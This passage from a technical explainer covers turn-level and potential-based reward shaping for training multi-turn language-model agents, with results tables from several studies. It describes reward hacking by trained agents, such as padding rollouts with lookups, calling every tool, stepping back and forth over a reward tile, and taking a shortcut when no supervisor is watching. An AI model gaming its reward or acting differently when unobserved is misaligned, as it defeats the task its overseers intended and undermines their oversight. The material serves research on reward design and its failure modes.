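The lookup becomes more likely in both rollouts that contain it, even though no rollout has solved the task. Merging the rewards would also encourage the lookup, but it would give booking the wrong flight the same +1.51. The turn-level formula avoids this, but it provides no training signal at turn 3, because booking the wrong flight, refusing and handing off all get zero. Training can't favor the right action over these three until a rollout succeeds.

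Suppose rollout 1 had booked the right flight. Its outcome advantage would be +1.73 and the others' −0.58. With α = 1, the correct lookup in rollout 2 would get −0.15, because the two bad turns that followed count fully against it. With α = 0.5 it would get +0.57. A smaller α makes later mistakes count less against early steps, but it also gives those steps less credit for a success.

If the reward for the lookup were 0.3 instead of 1, dividing by the standard deviation would leave all the turn-by-turn advantages in the table unchanged, because only one kind of reward varies in that turn. A designer who shrinks a shaping term to make it harmless may therefore find that normalization cancels the reduction.

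Following the method exactly takes many rollouts. To compare attempts at turn 2 fairly, they must all start from the same situation, but the rollouts in the example had already diverged by then. For a conversation of K turns, branching G ways at each turn except the last takes G^(K−1) rollouts. With four branches, three turns need 16 rollouts and the six turns of the original airline conversation need 1,024. All rollouts must also have the same number of turns. Wei and colleagues used the formula only on a two-turn task, where no extra branching is necessary, and switched to PPO for longer tasks. In PPO, each reward goes on the last token of its turn, and the value network supplies the baseline.

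### Results on search, games and software

In the two-turn experiment, Qwen2.5-7B could search Wikipedia once and then had to answer a trivia question. Training lasted 300 steps, with 21 rollouts per question and no KL penalty. The "outcome only" agent got rewards for its final answer and its formatting. The other two also got the rewards for a working search call and for finding the answer:

| Training | Search-call reward (maximum 0.2) | Exactly correct answers |
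|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 4.7% |
| Outcome only | 0 | 0% |
| All rewards merged into one score | 0.20 | 33.5% |
| Separate advantage for each turn | 0.20 | 50.1% |

The outcome-only agent stopped searching and became worse than the untrained model, even at formatting. Part of its deficit therefore comes from a breakdown in training that a KL penalty might have prevented. Comparing the last two rows is more informative. Both agents learned to search every time, but accuracy was about 17 percentage points higher for the one with separate advantages.

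On longer search tasks, with up to four turns and PPO, the advantage nearly disappears. Averaged over seven sets of questions, accuracy was 43.2% with a terminal reward, 42.9% with merged rewards and 44.7% with the judge's score for each turn. Wei and colleagues got the 43.2% by testing another team's published model and copied the 42.9% from a paper, so the 1.5-point gain over the terminal reward is weak evidence. The share of correctly formatted responses rose much more clearly, from 89.5% to 99.9%.

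The same experiments give a reason to be careful about cutting rollouts into single-turn exercises. When Wei and colleagues did this with the agent's own rollouts, accuracy was 33.5% with a terminal reward and 29.3% with turn-level rewards. The agents often earned high scores for their turns and low scores for their answers.

Wei and colleagues saw a large gain on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, where a 3-billion-parameter model had at most three turns of up to three moves each. PPO solved 38% of puzzles with a terminal reward, 51% with merged rewards and 66% with turn-level rewards. Each puzzle had only one box, so the reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target arrived exactly when the puzzle was solved. An unsuccessful attempt could earn only the 0.5 for describing the position in the required format, less a small penalty for each step. The gain must therefore come from the format reward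 and step penalty, or from the more precise timing of credit.

More frequent rewards do not always help. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on TextWorld, a family of text adventure games that can reward intermediate steps of a quest. They varied how often those rewards arrived and used two algorithms, PPO and RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. The untrained model completed 29% of the games:

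| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (completion only) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

Under PPO, the densest setting gave the best result, but the middle one eliminated the gain from training. Under RLOO, the first increase in frequency helped and the second made no difference. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that designers should tune reward density to the algorithm. Each setting has only one success rate, so the 29% could also be the result of an unlucky run. Either way, the experiment doesn't support a rule that more rewards are better.

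Their software experiment shows that failed attempts can earn different rewards without any turn-level reward. Qwen3-8B worked on programming tasks from SWE-Gym, and a program ran the tests at the end. The agent scored 4% before training. It scored 4.2% when trained with a reward only for passing every test, and 22% when the reward was the share of tests passed. Both rewards are terminal, but the second gives more to an attempt that passes half the tests than to one that passes none.

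The 22% may overstate how many tasks the agent completed, because Wang and Ammanabrolu say they report the share of tests passed for SWE-Gym. The graded reward trained the agent to increase that same share. Tests written by a language model were a poor substitute for the real tests in this experiment. Rewards based on them raised the score to only 7.2% or 9.3%, depending on the model.

### Demonstrations as an alternative

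A developer can also use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the agent to reproduce worked solutions. This can teach the agent a step that it would never try by itself, which no reward can do. The developer can fine-tune the agent once, before reinforcement learning, or repeat the fine-tuning between rounds of reinforcement learning.

Hao and colleagues compared these options on BFCL, a benchmark in which an agent calls several tools over a conversation. They trained two small models on 300 tasks, with a reward of 1 for a fully correct rollout and 0 for anything else. Average success rates afterwards were:

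| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0% | 1.5% |
| Demonstrations only | 16.75% | 20% |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 17.25% | 0% |
| One correct rollout added to each group | 1.5% | 0% |
| Hints in two of eight rollouts | 0% | 0.75% |
| Alternating with solutions to all-fail tasks | 20% | 23.25% |
| The same, plus written reflections on mistakes | 25.75% | 19.5% |

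Reinforcement learning alone made both models worse. In the smaller one, it raised the probability of the markers that open a tool call and end a turn, until the model produced almost nothing else. The model could still use tools when the call format was different. On a second benchmark, with unfamiliar tools and a different format, it scored 24.75%, close to the untrained model's 26%. It scored 0 with unfamiliar tools in the familiar format.

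Adding a correct rollout to each group did not help either model, even though every group then contained a success. Hao and colleagues suspect that the inserted rollouts, which the model had not written itself, shifted its outputs too far at each update. Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training on the same kind of solution did work. The supervised phases used correct solutions to the tasks on which all the agent's attempts had failed.

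In the table, Qwen3-1.7B went from 20% to 0% when reinforcement learning followed the warm-up demonstrations. Hao and colleagues attribute the drop to a format mismatch. Qwen3 expects a reasoning block before each answer, and the reinforcement learning prompts included an empty one, but the demonstrations had none. If this explanation is right, the result is more a reason to prepare data consistently than to avoid warm-ups.

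Training on demonstrations also made the smaller model dependent on the format it had seen. On the second benchmark, which used an unfamiliar format, the model scored 0 when trained only on demonstrations, and 8.75% and 12% when trained with the two alternating methods. All three scores were well below the untrained model's.

Wang and Ammanabrolu found that a warm-up on demonstrations greatly reduces the practice an agent needs. On TextWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 85% with 60 demonstrations followed by 400 practice rollouts, while practice alone took 5,000 rollouts to reach 88%. They then counted each demonstration as equal to ten rollouts and compared different mixtures with the same total. Using 100 demonstrations and no rollouts gave 95% on games like those in training and 55% on harder ones, while 60 demonstrations and 400 rollouts gave 85% and 59%. They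 take this as evidence that reinforcement learning is essential for harder games, but a lead of four points is weak support, particularly as 80 demonstrations and 200 rollouts gave only 35%. Demonstrations from a different household game did harm, and the policy collapsed soon after practice began.

None of these experiments compares demonstrations with turn-level rewards on the same task, and a developer can use both. Qian and colleagues first trained all the *UserRL* agents in their main comparison on conversations by GPT-4o. Without this step, the agents stopped improving early, even with turn-level rewards.

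### When the terminal reward is enough

A stronger starting model may need neither. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and a terminal reward on four kinds of task, including BFCL, where Hao and colleagues' smaller models had collapsed. The share of tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 26.4% to 30.2% on BFCL and from 61.6% to 72.4% on FrozenLake, the slippery grid. Even before this training, the model succeeded often enough for many groups to contain a success.

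However, the terminal reward did not make individual steps better. Zhu and colleagues put the trained and untrained models in identical situations partway through a task and scored the next action. The trained model did better in only 42.8% of situations on FrozenLake and 46.8% on a coding task. When they inserted a mistake just before that action, it did better in 65.7% and 67.3%. The model had mainly learned to recover from errors, which takes extra turns. With a quarter of the usual turns, its FrozenLake result was 28.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 30.3%.

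Turn-level rewards corrected this weakness on FrozenLake, where a program can calculate the exact value of every move. On BFCL, where no such calculation exists, methods with denser signals did about as well as plain GRPO. Zhu and colleagues also raised the 28.7% to 37.6% with a simpler change, keeping the terminal reward but varying the number of turns allowed during training.

An agent needs a turn-level reward most when every attempt fails in nearly every group and the developer has no other way to tell failures apart or produce successes. Other ways include a graded final score, suitable demonstrations, and easier tasks that use the same method. A turn-level reward can work only if the agent sometimes takes the step being rewarded and the scorer reliably recognizes it. It may also be justified when a single bad step is harmful in itself, as when the airline agent makes a change it cannot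 undo.

If most groups already contain both successes and failures, the terminal reward supplies a gradient by itself. An extra reward may not improve on that signal, and Modecrua and colleagues found that dense rewards hurt performance on the airline desk. Before training, a developer can check which situation applies by sampling a few hundred rollouts and counting how many groups contain a success and how many contain the step that the new reward is meant to encourage.

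## How a turn-level reward changes what the agent finally does

A bonus used to train the airline agent to look up bookings still rewards lookups after the agent has learned to make them. The bonus then acts as a second goal alongside the customer's request, and the two can conflict.

Suppose a lookup earns 0.3 and a successful booking change earns 1. One agent makes eight lookups and then hands the customer to a human. Another makes three lookups and completes the change 60% of the time. Their expected rewards depend on the size of the bonus:

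| Agent | 0.3 per lookup | 0.02 per lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Eight lookups, then a hand-off | 2.4 | 0.16 |
| Three lookups, 60% success | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 0.06 + 0.6 = 0.66 |

When each lookup earns a reward of 0.3, training favours the agent that never changes a booking. Even an agent that always succeeded after three lookups would earn less, only 1.9. Reducing the reward to 0.02 per lookup makes training favour the agent that does change bookings.

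### How large the bonus can be

Let b be the bonus per lookup, R the reward for success, n an agent's average number of lookups and p its success rate. The agent's expected reward is R·p + b·n. If agent 1 succeeds more often and agent 2 makes more lookups, agent 1 earns more as long as:

b < R · (p₁ − p₂) / (n₂ − n₁)

In the example, the limit is 0.6 / 5, or 0.12.

This limit on the bonus falls as the number of possible lookups rises. The airline desk's 40-turn cap allows 34 lookups. At 0.02 each, they earn 0.68, which again exceeds the 0.66 earned by the agent that does the job. To keep that agent ahead of one that spends all 40 turns on lookups, the bonus must be below about 0.016. To keep the bonus from outweighing a one-percentage-point difference in success rate, it must be below about 0.0003.

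Any positive bonus can give a less successful agent the higher total reward, but a small bonus limits how much success is lost. Suppose each bonus is b, a rollout can collect at most N of them, and success earns a terminal reward of R. The agent with the highest total reward then has a success rate at most b·N/R below the best achievable. If it fell further short, the most successful agent would have a higher total even without collecting any bonuses. With R = 1 and 40 turns, a bonus of 0.001 limits the loss to four percentage points. With a bonus of 0.02, the loss could be 80 points, so the guarantee is of little use.

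The agent would earn the most reward by making many lookups and then completing the change. The lookup bonus prevents the customer from getting the change only when lookups compete with the task, for example because the turns run out, a long conversation makes mistakes more likely, or a wrong change carries a penalty that a hand-off avoids. Otherwise, the bonus mostly makes the task take longer.

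### Repeated bonuses and one-time milestones

A bonus for every step favours long rollouts, because each extra step adds to the total and finishing the task ends the bonuses. For example, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write shaping rewards for small grid-world agents, which were not themselves language models. In one task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and got a high total reward, but it reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

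A one-time milestone bonus can't accumulate like this. If only the first retrieval of the right booking earns 0.3, both airline agents get 0.3, and their totals become 0.3 and 0.9. But Wang and colleagues point out that a one-time bonus can still change which rollouts the agent prefers. A single bonus of 0.3 can make a step worthwhile even if it lowers the chance of success by up to 30 percentage points.

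In the same experiments, shaping written by people raised success on the key-and-door task from 2.3% to 100%, but lowered success from 27.2% to 17.7% on a task of finding a goal across four rooms.

A high total reward with a low success rate is a natural warning sign, and the same researchers built an automatic check for it, but the check was unreliable. In three runs on another key task, average success rose from 71% to 100% when they removed the check, which suggests that it had raised false alarms. A working bonus also produces this pattern at first, while the agent is learning the early steps, so the pattern is more worrying when it persists.

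Designers can also cap the total reward. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), a completed task earns up to 1, with deductions for long or repetitive rollouts. A failed one earns at most 0.3, in proportion to the share of required actions it contains, and four identical calls reduce the reward to zero. Without the partial credit, all attempts would have earned the same reward on 38% of the training tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) rewards only complete success, so the agent can't earn reward for well-formed but useless tool calls. This removes the distortion caused by partial credit, but when every attempt at a task fails, they all earn the same reward again.

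### A small bonus can still push hard

The condition on b compares total rewards, but GRPO trains on advantages. As in the turn-by-turn formula, dividing by the standard deviation can cancel out the size of a bonus. Suppose four rollouts of one task contain eight, three, three and two lookups, and ordinary GRPO merges the bonuses into each rollout's total. The advantages are:

| Rollout | All four fail, either bonus | Rollout 3 succeeds, bonus 0.3 | Rollout 3 succeeds, bonus 0.02 |
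|---|---|---|---|
| 1: eight lookups | +1.71 | +1.30 | −0.40 |
| 2: three lookups | −0.43 | −0.75 | −0.64 |
| 3: three lookups | −0.43 | +0.62 | +1.72 |
| 4: two lookups | −0.85 | −1.16 | −0.68 |

With the smaller bonus, when one rollout succeeds, it gets by far the largest advantage, as intended. When all four fail, a bonus of 0.02 favours the eight lookups as strongly as a bonus of 0.3. An agent that mostly fails can therefore learn to pad its rollouts even with a bonus well below the limit. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for a bonus too small to reverse the order of the main rewards.

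Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, gave Qwen3 agents doing household tasks in a text game a bonus based on how well they predicted what they would see next. Whether the bonus was multiplied by 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, the agent ended with a success rate of 0% or 1%, against 49.5% without the bonus. When Wang kept the bonus but stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the agent reached 51.6%.

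### Rewarding the right calls

If a reward for calling the necessary tools doesn't penalize extra calls, an agent can maximize it by calling every tool. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained an agent to answer chemistry questions with a pool of 137 tools. When the reward measured only recall, the share of required tools that the agent called, the agent learned to call everything. Adding precision, the share of its calls that were required, stopped this. On a 100-point measure that combines the two, the agent scored 32.8 when trained with recall alone and 95.4 when trained with both.

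*ASTRA* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that solve a question through several subtasks. Rewarding recall alone made rollouts longer and longer until training collapsed, while rewarding precision alone made them much shorter. Training was stable when the reward was the harmonic mean of the two, which is lower when an agent uses more calls to solve the same subtasks. If a question has three subtasks, an agent that solves them in three calls gets a reward of 1, and one that takes eight calls gets 0.55. An agent that makes eight calls and solves nothing gets 0.

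Another option is to give the bonus only when the final answer is right, so the agent can't gain by failing. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) tested such a bonus in *Diversity Over Frequency*, using an agent that answers questions about photographs and can zoom in on the image. The agent zoomed in during about 20% of rollouts at the start. This rose to 100% with the bonus and fell to about 2% without it. Accuracy was almost the same, 59.9% with the bonus and 59.2% without. On a second set of questions, the agent trained with the bonus scored 74.5%, below both the agent trained without it (76.7%) and the agent before this training (77.6%).

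*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) takes the opposite approach, deducting 0.5 for each call that a judge labels unnecessary and not rewarding necessary ones. This gives the agent no reason to add calls, but if the judge is too strict, the agent may learn to avoid tools it needs. A correct answer with three calls judged unnecessary scores −0.5, while a wrong answer with no calls scores 0.

### Turn-level rewards on the airline desk

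The turn-level rewards that Modecrua and colleagues designed for an airline customer-service agent are a realistic example of turn-level rewards that failed. The reward of 0.1 for other changes to the database also applied to transferring the customer to a human, so an unnecessary hand-off received a higher reward than an ordinary message to the customer.

Modecrua and colleagues trained two Qwen models on the original airline tasks. They then tested them on 50 tasks from a later version of the benchmark, with four conversations per task:

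| Training reward | 30-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 58.0% | 63.8% |
| Terminal reward only | 68.0% | 64.6% |
| Original turn-level rewards | 54.0% | 57.3% |
| Recalibrated turn-level rewards | 69.5% | 66.7% |

With the original turn-level rewards, both models ended up below their starting points on the test tasks, and the larger one scored 14 percentage points lower than the version trained with only a terminal reward. During training, though, the two versions of the larger model had passed a similar share of rollouts, about 56%.

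If the 200 test conversations were independent, each pass rate would have a margin of error of about seven points. Repeated attempts at one task tend to have similar results, so the true margin is probably wider. The 14-point gap is too large to dismiss easily, but the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. *ASTRA* left the airline tasks out of its tests on the later version because earlier reports had questioned the grading quality.

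To find out what had gone wrong, Modecrua and colleagues analysed 5,952 training rollouts and compared how often each kind of turn occurred in those that passed and those that failed:

| Kind of turn | Passing rollouts | Failing rollouts | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the answer key | 68.4% | 1.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Near match | 54.2% | 45.8% | 0.5 to 0.99 | unchanged |
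| Lookup | 50.1% | 50.0% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other change to the database | 1.0% | 2.6% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Error | 12.0% | 88.0% | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Lookups were equally common in both groups, so they didn't predict success. An agent has to look up a booking to change it correctly, but these agents already did so whether or not they went on to succeed. The same analysis might show a large difference for an untrained agent that seldom makes a lookup, so a bonus that helps at the start of training can become useless later.

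The turn and outcome advantages also had opposite signs. For lookups, the turn advantage was about +0.05, but adding the outcome advantage brought the total to −0.65. For near matches, adding it changed the total from +0.11 to −0.11. The outcome advantage in failing rollouts was about −0.87, so training made a lookup in those rollouts less likely even when it had just earned a reward.

This conflict is probably minor. Passing rollouts give the same lookups a positive outcome advantage, so if lookups are equally common in passing and failing rollouts, the two effects should largely cancel. Modecrua and colleagues attribute only about 5% of the 14-point gap to the conflict.

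They attribute another 25% to a loss of focus. With only a terminal reward, 86.4% of the gradient went to turns that matched or nearly matched the answer key. The turn-level rewards reduced this to 47.5% and sent 26.5% to lookups and other changes, which were weak evidence of whether the customer got the right result.

### Recalibrating the rewards

Modecrua and colleagues turned this analysis into a procedure, which they call iterative reward calibration:

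1. Collect rollouts from the current agent and record which ones succeed.
2. Sort the turns into kinds, such as lookups, errors and matches with the answer key.
3. Measure the correlation between each kind of turn and success.
4. Set each reward in proportion to that correlation, or to zero if the correlation is weak.
5. Compute the resulting advantages and check that each kind of turn is encouraged or discouraged as intended.
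6. Repeat until the signs are right and the rewards track success well enough.

Two or three rounds were enough. An unnecessary hand-off now earned −0.1, while one that matched the answer key still earned 1.

They also changed the advantage formula to discount later rewards by 0.9 per turn and multiply the separate outcome advantage by 0.3, so that a failure at the end weighs less on earlier turns. On the recorded rollouts, this removed both conflicts of direction. But when they trained the larger model with the new formula and turn-level rewards that had not yet been recalibrated, it scored 56.5%, still below its starting point.

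The result for the smaller model is less convincing than it looks in the table above. The 66.7% is the top of the range the paper gives for a single version, 59.1% to 66.7%. A second version with recalibrated rewards and a higher learning rate reached only 62.0%, below the untrained model. A third reached 68.0%, but it also had a new prompt, a better method of comparing tool calls with the answer key, and much longer training. On the larger model, recalibration beat the terminal reward by only 1.5 points. The evidence that recalibration repairs a harmful reward is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves on a terminal reward.

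Because recalibration relies on correlation, it would also penalize a helpful kind of turn that occurs mainly on difficult tasks, where failure is more common. Comparing attempts at the same task would reduce this problem.

### How much of the gap comes from the reward

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights, is a serious confound. The larger model trained at 3 × 10⁻⁶ with the terminal reward and at 1 × 10⁻⁶ with the turn-level rewards. Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of the 14-point gap to this difference and only about four points to the reward design.

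That split is an estimate, because they report no pair of runs that differ only in learning rate. There are also reasons to doubt it. The turn-level run lasted 187 steps and the terminal one 60, so the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was almost the same in both. A low learning rate should also leave a model close to its starting 58%, not lower it to 54%, although a four-point drop is within the margin of error.

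The comparison is closer on the smaller model, where the learning rates were 2 × 10⁻⁶ with the terminal reward and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ with the turn-level rewards, and the gap was still 7.3 points. But here too the runs differed in length, at 60 and 116 steps, and the model with the terminal reward declined sharply after step 70. On the larger model, ordinary GRPO with only a terminal reward also ended at 54.0% after 480 steps. Long training may therefore have caused some of the damage that, from the table, seems to be due to turn-level rewards. The experiment gives good reason to distrust the original turn-level reward values, but it can't establish how much harm they did.

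### Whether better credit or more exploration helps

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested whether more precise credit assignment or more exploration would correct an agent that has learned to collect a bonus without doing the task. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small test environments, into text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of them. Some of these environments have two scores, an observed reward used to train the agent and a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted.

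In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track and earns a reward for each arrow tile it enters in the right direction. The trained agents instead stepped back and forth over one arrow. For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the observed reward rose to about 22 while the hidden score ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. Their hidden scores were up from −23 and −29 before training, but the models still hadn't learned to complete laps.

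In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut lowers the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor is present, though the designer wants the agent to avoid the shortcut either way. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25.

Island Navigation has a penalty for each step instead of a bonus. The agent loses a point per step, and the rollout ends when it reaches the goal, walks into water or has taken 50 steps. An agent that wanders for all 50 steps loses 50 points, but one that walks into the water after five steps loses only 5, so most of the agents learned to head for the water.

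Çağatan and Zhao tried several corrections:

- **Finer credit assignment.** They used GiGPO, a version of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same situation in different rollouts. It gave the same results on Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation.
- **A prompt that encouraged exploration.** On Absent Supervisor, the agent explored more at first, but settled on the shortcut once it had found it.
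- **A longer memory.** Showing the agent its last ten steps instead of two made no difference there either.
- **An entropy bonus.** A small one changed nothing important in the three environments where agents had gone wrong, and one ten times larger made their output incoherent.

None of these corrected the behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to exploration, because the models quickly find a rewarding habit and never try the better alternative. Their figures for Boat Race suggest a different explanation, that the observed reward barely favours completing laps. A much larger model that completed laps without this training earned an observed reward of 24, compared with 22 for stepping back and forth. Even if the trained agents had discovered laps, they would have had little incentive to switch. Finer credit assignment has the same limit, since it only traces the observed reward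 more accurately to the steps that earned it.

Exploration is a better explanation for Island Navigation, where the observed reward matches the designer's objective and reaching the goal gives far more reward than drowning. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model found the goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum, but other runs of the same model did not.

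## Shaping that keeps the best policy unchanged, and where the guarantee fails

The lookup bonus did harm because the agent kept what it had collected even when the customer got nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a form of shaping in which progress earns a bonus and losing that progress costs the same amount. The designer gives every state of the task a fixed score, called its potential and written Φ, and each turn earns the change in potential:

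F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the turn and s′ is the state after it. The discount factor γ, a number up to 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each turn of delay. Adding F to the task's reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, apart from rescaling the task's own reward, no other change preserves the best policy on every task. A different bonus can still preserve it on a particular task, but the designer has to know something about that task to be sure.

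In the example of the airline customer with the changeable ticket, suppose γ = 1 and Φ is 0.2 times the number of subgoals completed so far. The subgoals are retrieving the booking, finding the right flight and getting the customer's agreement. When the conversation ends, Φ is 0, whatever happened before.

| What the agent does | Shaping rewards | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the subgoals, changes the booking | +0.2, +0.2, +0.2, −0.6 | 1 | 1 |
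| Retrieves the booking, finds the flight, hands off | +0.2, +0.2, −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Looks up the same booking eight times, hands off | +0.2, seven zeros, −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hands off at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Repeated lookups earn nothing, and every total equals the task reward. The proof is short. Call the states of a rollout s₀ to s_N, where s_N is the state in which it ends. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards add up to:

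[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If Φ(s_N) is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is fixed before the agent acts. Shaping therefore shifts the total of every rollout from that starting state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

### Why the final state must have zero potential

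If the potential of the final state isn't zero, the agent can choose an ending for its leftover bonus. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first returns 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with zero reward for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. On the airline desk, keeping the potential at the end would turn the three subgoals back into ordinary milestone bonuses, and handing off after finding the flight would earn 0.4.

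The same applies when training cuts off a conversation at a time limit, such as 40 turns. The state it has reached is final for that rollout, so its potential has to count as zero, though the same state can keep its usual potential in a rollout that continues. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but this doesn't work, because the agent's total reward then still includes the potential of the state just before the end.

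The guarantee holds even if the potential is a poor guide to progress. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, relied on this when they trained simulated robots. They built the potential from a small model's judgments of which of two images was closer to the goal. Wrong judgments make the shaping less helpful but don't change which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko also kept updating the potential during training, which the theory permits.

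They capped the potential at 0.9, below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so that the last step still earned a positive reward. In the airline example, the final change earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If each subgoal were worth 0.4 instead of 0.2, the final change would earn 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The total would still be 1, but an algorithm that credits each turn mainly with its immediate reward would discourage the action that completes the task.

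### Why exact invariance cannot start learning

Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, state the result in terms of the quantity that training maximizes. If J_G(π) is the expected task reward of policy π, and J_Φ(π) is its expected total with shaping, then:

J_Φ(π) = J_G(π) − C

C is the average potential of the starting states. It doesn't depend on the policy, so its gradient is zero and the two objectives have the same policy gradient. Wherever the task reward gives a gradient that is zero or too small to use, the shaped reward does too.

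All the rollouts in a GRPO group start from the same state, so shaping changes each rollout's total reward by the same −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group's mean removes it. If the algorithm scores whole rollouts, the advantages are the same with and without shaping. When every rollout in a group fails, they all still get the same advantage, even if one completed every subgoal and another handed off immediately.

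A group of attempts that all fail is useful only if some failures score higher than others. Potential-based shaping gives every failure on a task the same total, which is also why the agent can't exploit it. A one-time milestone bonus separates failures because the agent keeps the bonus even if it later fails. The bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if some policy always passes the milestone and succeeds, since no other policy can then earn more. If success is uncertain, the bonus can change which policy is best.

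Potential-based shaping can still help an algorithm that gives each turn its own credit. Suppose the agent retrieves the booking, finds the flight and then hands off, with shaping rewards of +0.2, +0.2 and −0.4. The credit for a turn is its own reward plus the later ones, each multiplied by a weight for every turn of delay:

| Weight per turn of delay | Lookup | Flight search | Hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
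| 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

With a weight of 1, the credit for each turn in a failed rollout is minus the potential Φ of the state where the turn began. Any other action from that state would get the same credit if its rollout also failed, so on average the agent doesn't learn to prefer one action to another. Φ acts as a baseline here. If Φ is close to the true chance of success from each state, subtracting it makes the gradient estimate less noisy, and the agent learns faster once it has some successes.

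With a lower weight, the lookup earns +0.2 in a failed rollout, while handing off at once earns 0. This difference can get learning started, but only because the credit for the lookup leaves out part of the later deduction, so the proof no longer applies. A weight of 0.5 also rewards stalling. The lookup gets 0.1 if the agent hands off straight afterwards, but almost 0.2 if it stalls for ten turns first. Setting γ to 0.5 in the formula for F would restore the guarantee, but all failures would again score the same.

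PPO also leaves out part of the future, because it replaces some of the later rewards with its value network's prediction. An untrained network doesn't predict the deduction at the end, so early progress gets credit. That credit fades as the network learns that a state with a high potential also leads to a large deduction.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) describes the same process exactly for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table estimating the reward still to come for every action in every state. It compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose estimates start higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both make the same updates. They also behave identically if they choose actions by the differences between estimates, as nearly all such learners do. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded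 Offline Data* (2025) restates the equivalence and concludes that, on a fixed sequence of samples, shaping makes learning no more efficient than starting the estimates at the potential would.

A potential is therefore an initial guess about how good each state is, which experience later overwrites. The guess still affects how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora points out that an agent has to reach the goal at least once before it can find the best policy. This can take time exponential in the number of states and actions if the initial estimates are too low, but polynomial time if they are optimistic and the environment is predictable. Even a perfect potential may not be enough for fast learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the true value of every square on a 25-by-25 grid as the potential, and learning speed still depended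 on the agent's initial estimates. GRPO has no table or value network in which to store such a guess, so it can't use a potential this way.

### Potentials as a way to assign credit

Some recent methods use differences in potential without claiming that the best policy stays the same. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen2.5 agents on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. It estimates a state's potential as the average return of all visits to that state in the current group of rollouts, and treats two states as the same if the agent sees the same text. An action gets credit for leading to a state with a higher potential than the one it left. The algorithm compares this credit among actions taken from the same state, then adds the result to an advantage based on each rollout's own result. The added term gets more weight on tasks where few rollouts succeed.

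In one task, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. Three failed rollouts reached the closed cabinet. In one, the agent opened it, and in the other two it went to a countertop instead. The ordinary step-level advantage was −0.46 for all three actions. With the potential term, it became +0.33 for opening the cabinet, and −1.07 and −1.12 for going to a countertop.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter agent, adding the weighted term raised success from 89.7% to 93.0% on familiar kinds of task and from 83.7% to 88.7% on unfamiliar ones. Applying the term at full strength on every task instead lowered success on familiar kinds to 87.6%. Zheng and colleagues tried a cruder way to separate failed actions, giving failed rollouts a reward of −10 instead of 0. This reduced success from 90.2% to 50.5% under the same algorithm.

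This potential is an average of results, so it can't guide the agent when no rollout in the group succeeds. The step scores that Prakash and Buvanesh tested have the same limitation.

### A prediction reward that only resembles safe shaping

Wang gave household agents a bonus for correct predictions, which drove their success to zero even though it looks like potential-based shaping. The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, playing ALFWorld for up to 50 steps. They received 10 for completing the task, 0 for failing, and a penalty of 0.1 for each invalid action.

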